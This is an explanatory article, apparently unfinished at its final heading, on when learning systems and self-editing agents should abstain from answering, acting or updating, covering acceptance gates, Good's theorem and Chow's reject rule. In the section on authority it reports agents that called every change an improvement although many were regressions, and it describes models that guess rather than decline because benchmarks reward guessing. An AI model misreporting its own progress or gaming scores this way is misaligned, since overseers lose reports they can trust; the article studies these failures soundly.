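# Abstention in Learning Systems: When Declining to Update Is Safer Than Guessing

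## What it means for a learning system to abstain

A learning system abstains when it withholds an answer, an action or an update so that a default stays in place. For example, a chatbot may reply that it does not know, or a company may keep last month's model in service because the new one has not clearly outperformed it. Abstention matters most for systems that keep changing after release, because each change builds on the one before and an early mistake can affect every later change.

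Suppose a software agent, a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks, follows a page of written instructions. A second program proposes an edit to that page. The agent attempts the same 40 test tasks with each version and solves 24 with the old instructions and 26 with the new. The version now in use is the incumbent, the edited version is the candidate, and the 40 tasks are the evaluation set. Adopting the candidate would be a promotion, and the rule for deciding whether to adopt it is an acceptance gate.

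According to Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, the usual gate for agents that edit their own instructions keeps any edit that raises the overall score. Suppose an edited version solves five tasks that the current version missed and fails three that the current version solved. The usual gate would keep the edit. But if the two versions were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning each of those eight disagreements, and the edited version would win five or more about 36 percent of the time. It would win all eight only 1 time in 256. Wang and colleagues use these two results to explain their own gate, which counts eight wins and no losses as significant, but not five wins and three losses. When the evidence falls short, their gate abstains and the current version stays.

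### Answers, actions and updates

Researchers have mostly studied abstention as withholding an answer. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of work on language models, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention as refusing to answer a query, and they count hedged and partial replies as weaker forms. Under the classical reject rule, for instance, a system declines to answer when its confidence is below a set threshold. A wrong answer can do damage, but the exchange itself changes nothing in the world, and the person who asked can look elsewhere.

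When a system takes actions, abstaining too late can do harm. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel agent program that is told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. It cancels first, then finds no suitable seat and reports that the rebooking failed, leaving the traveller with no flight. Admitting doubt after the cancellation doesn't help, so the test checks the record of tool calls as well as the final message. It has 263 pairs of tasks, in which one version calls for action and a nearly identical version calls for restraint. A program that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Of the 17 models tested, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5 percent of pairs.

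A lasting update differs from a single answer or action because it changes the system that will produce all later ones. If the update is withheld, the current version keeps working. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that engineers can often restore an earlier version if an update goes wrong. However, they cannot recover the computing time already spent or the improvements that a different path would have produced. Later candidates also start from the version that the gate let through.

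### Four outcomes

When a gate promotes a candidate, the result is a good promotion if the candidate truly improves performance and a harmful promotion if it makes true performance worse. When the gate keeps the incumbent, the result is a missed improvement if the candidate was truly better and a correct refusal otherwise. Promoting a candidate that leaves true performance unchanged is still a false promotion because it brings no true gain, though the only loss may be the effort of installing it.

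Nobody knows whether a candidate is truly better than the incumbent when the decision is made, and it may remain unclear afterwards. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, the incumbent, and then produced a candidate that scored 0.43 points higher on the images they used for development. On 25,000 fresh draws from a separate pool, only the candidate was right on 401 and only the incumbent on 405, so the gate kept the incumbent. A final check on 12,804 further images put the candidate 0.04 points ahead. The refusal may have been correct or may have missed a tiny improvement, but it made very little difference.

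A system that promotes nothing avoids harmful promotions, but it can perform much worse as a result. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues let a program adjust its own settings for numerical integration, a task small enough that they knew the true merit of every setting. With a gate that rejected every change, the program finished with 47 percent of the problems solved. With a gate that adopted whatever looked better on eight samples, it made at least one harmful promotion in 76.5 percent of runs but still finished at 76 percent, presumably because later promotions repaired most of the damage. Their statistical gate made no false promotion in 2,000 runs and finished at 78 percent, only two points higher, with about nine times as many comparisons.

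### The break-even rule

How sure should a gate be before it promotes? Let G be the gain if the candidate is better, H the harm if it is worse, and p the probability, on all the evidence, that it is better. Promotion is then worth pG − (1 − p)H on average, while keeping a stable incumbent is worth zero. Promotion pays when

p > H / (G + H).

If the gain G and the harm H are equal, the system should accept any candidate with a better than even chance of being an improvement. If G = 1 and H = 4, the threshold is 0.8, so the system should reject a candidate with a 70 percent chance of being better. Candidates with no effect add nothing to the expected value, so p is the probability that a candidate is better, given that it makes a difference.

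Doctors have used the same algebra for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, asked how probable a disease must be before treatment makes sense. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), or equivalently H/(B + H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Pauker and Kassirer also worked out when a doctor should test further before choosing. An acceptance gate can also test further if more test tasks are available and there is enough compute to run them.

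Wang and colleagues apply the formula to individual tasks. They weight the loss of a task that the incumbent already solved λ times as heavily as the gain of a new one, and require the candidate's share of the disagreements to exceed λ/(1 + λ) by a margin that chance would seldom produce. With λ = 4 the required share is again 0.8, but here it is a proportion of tasks, not a probability that the candidate is better. The test is severe enough that eight wins and no losses no longer suffice, because a candidate exactly at break-even would get that result about 17 percent of the time. Fourteen straight wins are needed to bring that probability under 5 percent.

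An incumbent model can get worse over time, which the calculation so far ignores. For example, a model that predicts patients' risk can lose accuracy as the patients and their treatments change. Suppose that keeping the incumbent loses D over the period in question, and that a new candidate would avoid this loss. Refusing to update is then worth −D instead of zero, and the threshold falls to (H − D)/(G + H). With G = 1, H = 4 and D = 1, it drops from 0.8 to 0.6. Once D reaches H, even a candidate that is certain to be worse than the incumbent is today does no more harm than waiting. If the candidate would decline just as fast as the incumbent, D is subtracted from both options and cancels, so the threshold returns to 0.8.

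### Significance, power and repeated tests

The rule needs p, which a statistical test does not supply directly. A test's significance level is the highest probability that it passes a candidate no better than the incumbent. Its power is the probability that it passes a candidate that is better by a stated amount. Both are calculated by assuming how good the candidate is, but a gate needs the probability that a candidate is better given that it passed. Calculating that also requires the share of all tested candidates that are better than the incumbent.

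Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, show how far apart the two directions can be. Their subject is the online experiment, in which a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors. If r is the share of ideas that truly help and α the chance that a useless one passes, the share of passes that are false is

α(1 − r) / [α(1 − r) + power × r].

Published estimates of r range from 8 percent for Airbnb's search to 33 percent at Microsoft, with 10 percent for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. When r is 10 percent, α is 0.025 and power is a respectable 80 percent, 22 percent of passes are false. At 20 percent power, more than half are false. A test with low power therefore misses most real improvements, and its passes are less trustworthy.

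Small tests have little statistical power. Kohavi and colleagues criticize a published experiment that reported a 337 percent increase in the rate at which visitors signed up or bought, based on 12 successes among 75 visitors to the new page and 3 among 82 visitors to the old one. They calculate that the company would have needed about 41,600 visitors for each version to detect even a 10 percent improvement with 80 percent power.

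Self-editing agents face similar odds with smaller samples. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 separate questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites beat the instruction already in use, depending on the model and task.

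Repeated testing makes a false promotion more likely. Suppose a gate runs twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level on candidates that are all worthless. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. One remedy is to fix an error budget, the total probability of a false promotion allowed over the whole series, and divide it among the tests. Running each of the twenty tests at 0.25 percent keeps the total below 5 percent. But stricter tests have less power to detect real improvements. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, a test limited to 512 observations had a 29 percent chance of passing a modest but real improvement at the 5 percent level. By the tenth test in a series with a shrinking error allowance, that chance was below 5 percent.

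Most loops also reuse one evaluation set, so their tests are not independent. They then pick the highest scorer among several candidates, and that score is usually due partly to luck. In Hu and Tang's runs where the gate kept any candidate that scored better, the final score on 16 reused questions overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when 256 questions were used. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only a single comparison and does not control the error rate over a series of them.

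### A hundred candidates

Suppose 100 candidates arrive and 10 are real improvements, the rate reported for Booking.com and Netflix. A loose gate passes 9 of the 10 and 36 of the other 90. A strict gate, with a 5 percent significance level and 60 percent power, passes 6 of the 10 and on average 4.5 of the other 90. In the table, the gain from a good promotion is 1 and H is the average harm from a false one.

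| Gate | Good promotions | False promotions | Missed improvements | Correct refusals | Net value, H = 0.05 | Net value, H = 0.5 | Net value, H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 9 | 36 | 1 | 54 | 7.2 | −9 | −135 |
| Strict | 6 | 4.5 | 4 | 85.5 | 5.8 | 3.8 | −12 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loose gate collects three more improvements but also makes 31.5 more false promotions. It comes out ahead only if 3 is greater than 31.5 × H, that is, if the harm from a bad promotion is less than about a tenth of the gain from a good one. The average harm may well be that low where most of the 90 are harmless duds and a bad promotion is quick to reverse.

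In the last column, refusing every promotion beats both gates. Only 6 of the strict gate's 10.5 promotions are real improvements, or 57 percent, while the break-even rule for H = 4 requires 80 percent. Refusing everything beats the strict gate whenever the harm from a false promotion is more than 1.33 times the gain from a real one. To be worth running at H = 4, the strict gate would have to let through no more than 1.5 of the 90, which means a significance level of about 1.7 percent with no loss of power. That requires a larger evaluation set, because lowering the level on the same data would also reject some of the six good promotions.

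The arithmetic treats each candidate separately, but in a real loop each promotion changes the incumbent that the next candidate must beat. Hu and Tang found no overall benefit over whole runs from the stricter gates they tried. On a question-sorting task, a significance test at the 5 percent level ended 7 points below the simple keep-if-better rule with one model and 12 points below it with a larger one. They suggest this may be because an incumbent promoted partly by luck has an inflated score that later candidates must beat, so a loose gate may become stricter by itself.

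### Weak evidence and evidence without authority

The five wins and three losses in the opening case are weak evidence. They are relevant because the agent attempted the tasks, but there are too few to tell a real gain from chance, so more tasks would help.

Some evidence lacks authority, and collecting more of it does not help. A source has authority if it is relevant to the goal, independent of the candidate, and outside the candidate's influence. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested an agent that repeatedly made changes in pursuit of a goal that could be measured only through the behaviour of simulated users. The agent had no access to that measurement. It called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56 percent of them the measured result had stayed level or dropped. If an agent reports success whether or not it has succeeded,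 its reports give a gate no reason to change p, however many there are.

Park and Choi then tried a stronger judge, a model that read the full text of the work, the list of changes and its own earlier verdicts. It could read everything except the users' response. It rejected 38 percent of the real improvements, and 44 percent of the cycles it accepted were real regressions. Their study is a preliminary, pilot-scale draft, so the percentages may not carry over to other agents and tasks, but the mechanism is plausible and others have described it in general terms. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, says that the quality of the signal standing in for human judgment limits how far any such loop can improve.

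When Park and Choi gave the same judge a task whose success anyone could verify from the text itself, it no longer accepted any cycle that had brought no gain. A source can thus have authority over one goal but not another, and the gate's designer must determine which case applies before counting wins and losses.

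## Whether a rational learner ever has reason to ignore evidence

The mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. His example is a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford holds him guilty even if the ship arrives safely, because he had no right to be confident. William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that believing what is true and avoiding believing what is false are separate aims, and that a person can achieve the second perfectly by believing nothing. He compared this to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. James accepted believing beyond the evidence only where a person has to choose, the choice matters and the evidence cannot settle it.

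An acceptance gate should accept good updates and reject bad ones, and a designer who sets it to refuse every candidate gives up the first aim to achieve the second. Clifford and James disagreed about what to do when evidence is insufficient, but neither recommended ignoring evidence that a person could easily get. Decision theorists later proved that, under certain assumptions, a rational agent never expects to gain by ignoring such evidence.

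### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof that a rational agent has no reason to ignore free evidence. His agent is a Bayesian that gives each possibility a probability, revises these by the rules of conditional probability, and picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average payoff weighted by probability. Good showed that if this agent can make a free observation before choosing, looking first never has a lower expected utility than choosing at once. Its expected utility is strictly higher if no single act would be best after every possible result.

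The proof compares two sums. Let P(Hᵢ, Eₖ) be the probability that hypothesis Hᵢ is true and the observation gives result Eₖ, and let uᵢⱼ be the payoff of act Aⱼ when Hᵢ is true. An agent that chooses at once must use one act for all results, so its expected utility is

maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ, Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

An agent that looks first can choose a different act for each result, which gives

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ, Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

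The second sum cannot be smaller, because the act that was best overall remains available after every result, and the agent switches only when another act does better. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income. It does at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each state as by imposing one regime on all of them.

Good was not the first to prove this. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left a private note with a similar proof, published much later as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another forerunner, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. She gave two arguments about a person who makes a series of bets. In the first, the person's probabilities match the real frequencies of the events, and with more information the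 person wins at least as much. In the second, the probabilities need not match, and with more information the person only expects to win at least as much, which is the kind of claim Good's theorem makes.

### A free test of a candidate

Suppose an agent scores +1 for promoting a candidate that is better than the incumbent and −2 for promoting one that is worse, and it assigns probability 0.6 to the candidate being better. Promotion scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, so the agent keeps the incumbent and gets 0. Now someone offers the agent a free test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether the candidate is better or worse.

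| | Test passes | Test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate is better | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Candidate is worse | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Contribution of promoting | 0.48 − 0.16 = +0.32 | 0.12 − 0.64 = −0.52 |

After a pass, the probability that the candidate is better rises to 0.48/0.56, or 86 percent, and the agent promotes it. After a fail, the probability drops to 27 percent, and the agent keeps the incumbent. Promoting without the test has an expected value of −0.2, which is the sum of +0.32 from cases where the candidate would pass and −0.52 from cases where it would fail. The free test is therefore worth +0.32, because it lets the agent promote only after a pass.

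The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The observation costs nothing in money, time or lost opportunities, and making it does not change what the acts are worth.
- The agent has a single probability for every possibility, including how likely each result is if the candidate is better and if it is worse.
- The agent learns exactly which one of several mutually exclusive results occurred.
- It revises its probabilities without error, then maximises expected utility, and knows in advance that it will do both.

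The theorem also holds for weak evidence, so weakness alone is no reason to ignore it. If a test is right only 51 percent of the time and the agent knows this, the result will seldom change its decision, but looking at it does no harm. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to agents that learn nothing for certain and only become more or less confident of what they have observed.

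### Trusting a source too much

Suppose the test in the example is really a coin flip, but the agent believes it is right 80 percent of the time. The test passes half of all candidates, good and bad alike, and the agent promotes each one that passes. The true average payoff is half of −0.2, or −0.1. The agent would do better to ignore the test and keep the incumbent.

This does not contradict Good, because the agent calculated its expected gain of 0.32 from its own probabilities, which were wrong. The agent has Hosiasson's second guarantee but not the first. If the test is right with probability q, promoting after a pass is worth 1.4q − 0.8 on average, so trusting the test loses money whenever q is below about 57 percent, even if the test is slightly better than a coin flip.

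A Bayesian can reasonably reply that the agent should have been unsure about the test and included that doubt in its calculation. Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with a racecourse tipster. The bettor doesn't have to think the tipster is reliable, but needs some opinion about how reliable the tips are. Suppose the agent thinks the test is equally likely to be a real instrument that is right 80 percent of the time or a coin flip. It then treats the test as 65 percent accurate, and a pass raises the probability of an improvement to 74 percent. The break-even rule here requires more than two thirds for promotion, so a pass is enough. If the agent gives the real instrument less than a 24 percent chance, even a pass leaves the probability below two thirds, and the agent keeps the incumbent whatever the result because it has considered the evidence and found it too weak to act on.

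How much this helps depends on whether the agent can find out how good the test is. If the agent gives even odds that the test is real, but it is in fact a coin flip, the agent still promotes after every pass and loses 0.1 on average. It could correct this quickly by checking past results against known outcomes. If five of ten past results were right, the probability that the test is real drops from 50 to about 10 percent, and the agent stops acting on it. Without known outcomes, the agent has only the pass rate. A real test would pass 56 percent of candidates and a coin flip 50 percent, so the agent would need about 160 results on average to tell them apart well enough to stop. Tests that a candidate writes for itself are even worse, because the candidate can influence the results.

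The agent may also have left the truth out of its list of possibilities. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, studied a Bayesian who predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a signal that is in fact irrelevant. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the loss is 1.4 for wrongly predicting "yes" and 1 for wrongly predicting "no". Someone who ignores the signal always predicts "no" and loses 0.5 on average. The Bayesian starts with a standard prior that favours no particular relationship between signal and outcome, and after only four examples, chance patterns often lead it to predict "yes". Grünwald and Halpern report that its average loss is about 14 percent higher than if it ignored the signal, although counting all 256 equally likely samples gives a figure closer to 11 percent.

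The reason is that the usual priors give zero probability to the signal being exactly irrelevant. Grünwald and Halpern suggest putting half the probability on irrelevance, which is another form of the Bayesian reply. They also show that if the signal completely determined the outcome, a person who ignored it would lose an extra 0.5 per prediction. That is about seven times the extra loss they calculated for the Bayesian with a useless signal. A small sample therefore gives a learner reason to start with more doubt about a source, but little reason to ignore it permanently.

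### When looking makes an agent less certain

When an agent has no idea how a test relates to the thing it is meant to measure, some theorists hold that it should use a set of probabilities instead of inventing a single one. Conditioning on evidence can widen such a set, an effect called dilation, which Seidenfeld and Wasserman analysed in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). Grünwald and Halpern give a simple example in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007). A fair coin is tossed twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is exactly one half. After seeing the first toss, whether heads or tails, the observer can only say that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

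Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with Good's result. Suppose, with the earlier payoffs, that 90 percent of candidates from a certain source are known to be improvements. Promoting one is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7. A new test is then run, but nobody knows whether passing it is a good sign or a bad one. After either result, the probability that the candidate is better could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that guards against the worst case now refuses to promote, because the worst-case payoff is −2. It gives up 0.7 on average, and before the test it would have accepted a lower payoff to avoid seeing the result.

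Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the test gives the best guarantee in a case like this. Whatever the hidden relationship, 90 percent of the candidates are still better overall, so an agent that promotes without looking at the test is certain to average 0.7. They compare the agent to a doctor choosing between treatments for flu and tuberculosis who learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some districts, but a doctor who doesn't know which ones will usually ignore the address.

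Teddy Seidenfeld argued from the same mathematics that an agent that would pay to avoid free information is using a flawed decision rule, because the rule guards against the worst case separately after each result. Grünwald and Halpern agree that this rule does badly, but they consider ignoring the information a reasonable alternative. Their proof also applies only when the agent knows nothing about the relationship and the payoffs don't depend on the test result. A little knowledge can change the answer. If the designer knows that the test is equally accurate on good and bad candidates and no worse than chance, a pass leaves the probability between 0.9 and 1, and even the most cautious agent can promote.

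In this example, the agent that ignores the evidence promotes the candidate, while the agent that uses it abstains. Ignoring evidence and keeping the incumbent are therefore different kinds of caution, and they can conflict.

### Evidence with a hidden cost

Few real observations are free. If running the 80 percent test used computing time worth 0.35, the agent would lose by running it, since the result is worth only 0.32. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes a common view that every apparent exception to Good's theorem involves a hidden loss of this sort. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Reading a plot summary first is free, but it spoils the novel, so the reader is better off choosing without it. Good also applied his argument to evidence already in hand, treating a look at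 one's own records as another observation. An agent may thus have reason to leave its records unread, but only if it would lose more by reading them than it is likely to gain.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, which is harder to explain by the burden of gathering or using evidence. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A quick glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring ones, with the true one in the middle, but the viewer cannot tell which three the glance has left open. If the hand points to 53, the viewer is left with 52, 53 and 54, and two of those are even. The glance therefore always favours the wrong answer to whether the number is odd. Someone offers two bets, one on odd and one on even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Without looking, the viewer gives each bet a 50 percent chance of winning and declines both. After looking,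 the viewer gives the losing bet a two-thirds chance of winning, buys it and loses 60 cents.

Philosophers dispute whether perception works like this, and the example fails if the glance makes the viewer much more confident of the middle position than of its neighbours. The example still shows that the third assumption in the list matters, because a learner that cannot tell exactly what it has observed may be misled by its observations in a way it could have predicted.

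### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Learners also receive evidence that their own thinking is faulty. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, imagines an AI agent that reads a software library's source code and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit it. A reviewer with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without finding any particular mistake. The code is first-order evidence about whether the library can be exploited, while the warning is higher-order evidence about whether the agent reasoned well.

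Philosophers disagree about what the agent should now believe. On one view, the warning defeats the support the code provided, so the agent should drop its conclusion even though it was right. On another, the agent's reasoning is still sound, so it should reject the misleading warning. Others hold that the agent can reasonably keep its conclusion while accepting that it is probably not justified in holding it, an uncomfortable combination called epistemic akrasia.

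The practical argument for deferring to warnings is that an agent usually can't tell a misleading warning from an accurate one. If most warnings are accurate, always deferring works better than never deferring. Agolli replies that an artificial agent may have information about its own errors that its self-assessment cannot use, and that a reviewer's overall record is weak evidence of the reviewer's accuracy in cases where the reviewer and the agent disagree.

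Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an agent reaches 1,000 conclusions, 800 of them sound, and a reviewer classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly. The reviewer flags 180 defective conclusions and 80 sound ones, so 69 percent of its warnings are right. The agent then rechecks the flagged conclusions using information that the reviewer lacks, and stands by 80 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the defective ones, which makes 64 sound and 36 defective. The reviewer is wrong in 64 of these 100 cases, so always deferring to it would discard more sound conclusions than defective ones. This result depends on how accurate the recheck is. If the agent stood by half of each kind, it would keep 40 sound conclusions and 90 defective ones, and it should defer to the reviewer. Whether current AI agents can recheck their work well enough is an empirical question that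 Agolli's argument does not settle.

### Changing a belief and changing a policy

An agent with those 100 conclusions should be 64 percent confident in each. If acting on a sound conclusion is worth +1 and acting on a defective one is worth −2, the agent should still not act on any of them, because 64 percent is below the two thirds needed. Agolli reaches a similar position without a calculation. A warning can be a good reason to check further, qualify a report or delay, even when the agent has good grounds to keep its belief.

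Good's theorem concerns using evidence in a decision, and the agent can use the evidence and still decide to change nothing. Suppose the candidate has a 60 percent chance of being better than the incumbent, and a test is right only 55 percent of the time. If the candidate passes, that chance rises to 64.7 percent. The agent should accept the new probability but still keep the incumbent.

A gate is often right to decline an update when the evidence is weak, but it should usually keep a record of the result. If the candidate passes a second, independent test of the same quality, the probability rises to 69.1 percent, which is high enough to justify promotion. If the gate had discarded the first pass as inconclusive, its estimate after the second would still be 64.7 percent, and it would miss a promotion that the combined evidence supports.

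Ahmed and Salow separate learning from acting in another way. They advise making the act depend on the answer to a question whenever this is free, whether or not one ever learns the answer. The person offered bets on the clock could program a computer to read the hand exactly and place the winning bet, which avoids the misleading glance because the person need not look at all. A designer can do the same by fixing the rule for promotion before a test and letting a program apply it.

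Changing what a system predicts without changing how it behaves is harder when the system learns by adjusting the weights of a neural network, because the same adjustment alters both. Its designers can still keep the old weights in use while they examine the new ones.

### Suspended judgment in machines

Philosophers call the neutral attitude between belief and disbelief suspended judgment. In *Abstaining machine learning*, Schuster (2025) compares it with classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) that can also decline to choose a category.

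Schuster distinguishes two reasons for abstaining. An input may be ambiguous, such as a tumour with some features of a benign growth and some of a malignant one. The system then abstains because the evidence does not favour any answer clearly enough, and Schuster likens this to a person who suspends judgment for lack of a good reason to believe either way. Or an input may be an outlier that resembles nothing in the training data, such as a cat shown to a program that identifies dog breeds. In that case, the strangeness of the input is itself a reason to abstain.

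Her second distinction is between attached and merged systems. In an attached system, one part picks an answer and another checks whether that answer is certain enough to release. In a merged system, abstaining is one of the outputs that the classifier learns to give. Designers can train it by setting a penalty of, say, 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and 0.2 for abstaining. Schuster argues that only merged systems come close to suspending judgment, because an attached system has already answered the original question and its second part answers a different one, about certainty.

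She prefers merged systems partly because they can learn on their own when to abstain, and can show which features of an input led them to do so. In one experiment she describes, researchers gave random labels to 10 percent of a classifier's training images and put a smudge on each of those images. The classifier learned to abstain on smudged images without being told to, in effect identifying an unreliable source of training data. A heat map showed that it was responding to the smudge.

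By Schuster's criteria, most acceptance gates are attached systems. Another component has already proposed the candidate, and the gate only checks whether the evidence is good enough to adopt it. This makes a gate a poor model of human suspended judgment, but it may be a better safeguard for the same reason. If the component that proposes a change also learns when to hold back, a fault in its training can damage both abilities. A separate gate can use evidence that the proposer was never given.

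### People who skip weak signals

Unlike Good's agent, people make errors when they revise their beliefs. Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart (2022), in *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, asked people to categorise sequences of noisy visual stimuli. An ideal observer in such a task would use every stimulus and give the clearer ones more weight. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* sets out a rule of this kind for evidence whose source may switch at any moment. The rule expresses belief as the log odds between two possible sources, adjusts it for the chance of a switch, and adds the weight of each new item.

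Drevet and colleagues found that people updated their beliefs only when a stimulus seemed reliable enough, and discarded up to a third of the stimuli. This account explained people's choices better than previously proposed strategies. The tendency to discard stimuli was stable when people were tested again, and was related to their confidence in what they saw. It also made their decisions more accurate.

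An ideal observer never gains by ignoring evidence, but a person might, because each update to a belief can add random error. Suppose someone sees six clear items that each move the belief 0.5 towards the truth and three faint ones that each move it 0.05, and every update adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Using all nine items moves the belief 3.15 towards the truth with a total error of √9 = 3, so the person ends up on the correct side about 85 percent of the time. Using only the six clear items moves it 3.0 with a total error of √6, or about 2.4, and the person is right about 89 percent of the time. In this simple model, an extra item helps only if it moves the belief at least about half as far as the average item already used.

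The result is consistent with Good's theorem if the errors count as a drawback of processing evidence. A reasoner whose updating is noisy has reason to ignore evidence below some threshold of strength, and that threshold should fall as its updating becomes more precise. The people in this experiment also screened stimuli by how reliable they seemed. A learner that ignored weak evidence only when it contradicted its current belief would also change its mind less often, but its errors would build up in one direction.

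## Answering or declining: the reject rule and language models that guess

Participants in Drevet and colleagues' experiment discarded weak evidence before deciding. A system can instead use all its evidence, find the most probable answer, and then decline to give it. C. K. Chow set out the standard rule for when to decline in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

### Chow's rule

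Suppose a sorting machine reads handwritten postcodes, and a clerk reads every envelope that the machine declines. A correct reading costs nothing, an error costs 1, and declining costs d, the price of the clerk's time. If the machine's most probable reading has probability p, giving that reading costs 1 − p on average. Any other reading is more likely to be wrong, so the machine only has to compare its best reading with declining. It should answer when 1 − p is no more than d, which means

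p ≥ 1 − d.

If a misdirected letter costs a dollar and having a clerk read the envelope costs 20 cents, the confidence threshold is 0.8. If the machine is 70 percent confident in its reading, using it would cost 30 cents on average, so the envelope should go to the clerk. At 90 percent confidence, the average cost would be only 10 cents, so the machine should use its reading. This is the same break-even rule as for promotion, since compared with declining at cost d, a correct answer gains d and a wrong one loses 1 − d.

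The rule also ensures that, in the long run, at most a fraction d of the readings the machine gives are wrong, because each has at most a probability d of being wrong.

### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose the machine's confidence matches how often it is right, and it is 98 percent sure of 500 envelopes, 90 percent sure of 200, 70 percent sure of 200 and 40 percent sure of the last 100. The table shows what happens as it declines more envelopes, with the clerk still costing 0.2.

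| Envelopes the machine reads | Coverage | Errors | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 150 | 15% | 150 |
| At least 70 percent sure | 90% | 90 | 10% | 110 |
| At least 90 percent sure | 70% | 30 | 4.3% | 90 |
| At least 98 percent sure | 50% | 10 | 2% | 110 |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Chow's rule picks the point on the curve with the lowest total cost, which here is at 70 percent coverage. If the clerk cost 0.5 per envelope, the threshold would fall to 0.5 and the best coverage would be 90 percent.

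The rule depends on calibration. When a calibrated system is 80 percent confident, for example, it is right 80 percent of the time. Suppose the machine reported 85 percent confidence for the 200 envelopes it reads correctly only 70 percent of the time. It would then read them instead of passing them to the clerk, and the total cost would rise from 90 to 110. The curve would not change, because the machine would still rank the envelopes in the same order.

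Calibration alone is not enough. A machine that was right 85 percent of the time and reported 85 percent confidence for every envelope would be calibrated, but its confidence would not show which envelopes to decline. The risk would stay at 15 percent however many it passed to the clerk.

Conformal prediction can give a guarantee even when calibration is in doubt. An operator takes 999 envelopes whose postcodes are known and that the machine has not seen in training. The machine scores each true code for implausibility, and the 950th lowest score becomes the cutoff. For a new envelope, the machine lists every code that scores at or below the cutoff. If the new envelope comes from the same source as the others, its true code's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the list contains the true code at least 95 percent of the time. The machine can answer when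 the list holds exactly one code and decline otherwise.

The guarantee is an average over all envelopes, including those the machine declines. If 600 of 1,000 lists contain a single code and all 50 misses are among them, 8.3 percent of the machine's answers are wrong. Poor confidence figures also tend to produce longer lists, so the machine declines more often.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

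A language model can decline by replying "I don't know", but models often guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

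Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out from other facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage. But a program could in principle avoid hallucinating by answering only a fixed list of questions and arithmetic problems, and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

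Later training could teach a model to decline, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a 1 in 365 guess at a birthday beats declining. In Chow's terms, declining is penalized as much as an error, so d = 1 and the threshold is zero. If two models have the same knowledge and only one declines when its confidence is low, the other gets the higher score.

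Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its grading guide such a reply may still score below an answer with invented facts. Developers who train or choose models by these scores therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess. Kalai and colleagues make a convincing case that this incentive exists, but they do not measure how much of the guessing in current models it causes.

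### Stating the penalty in advance

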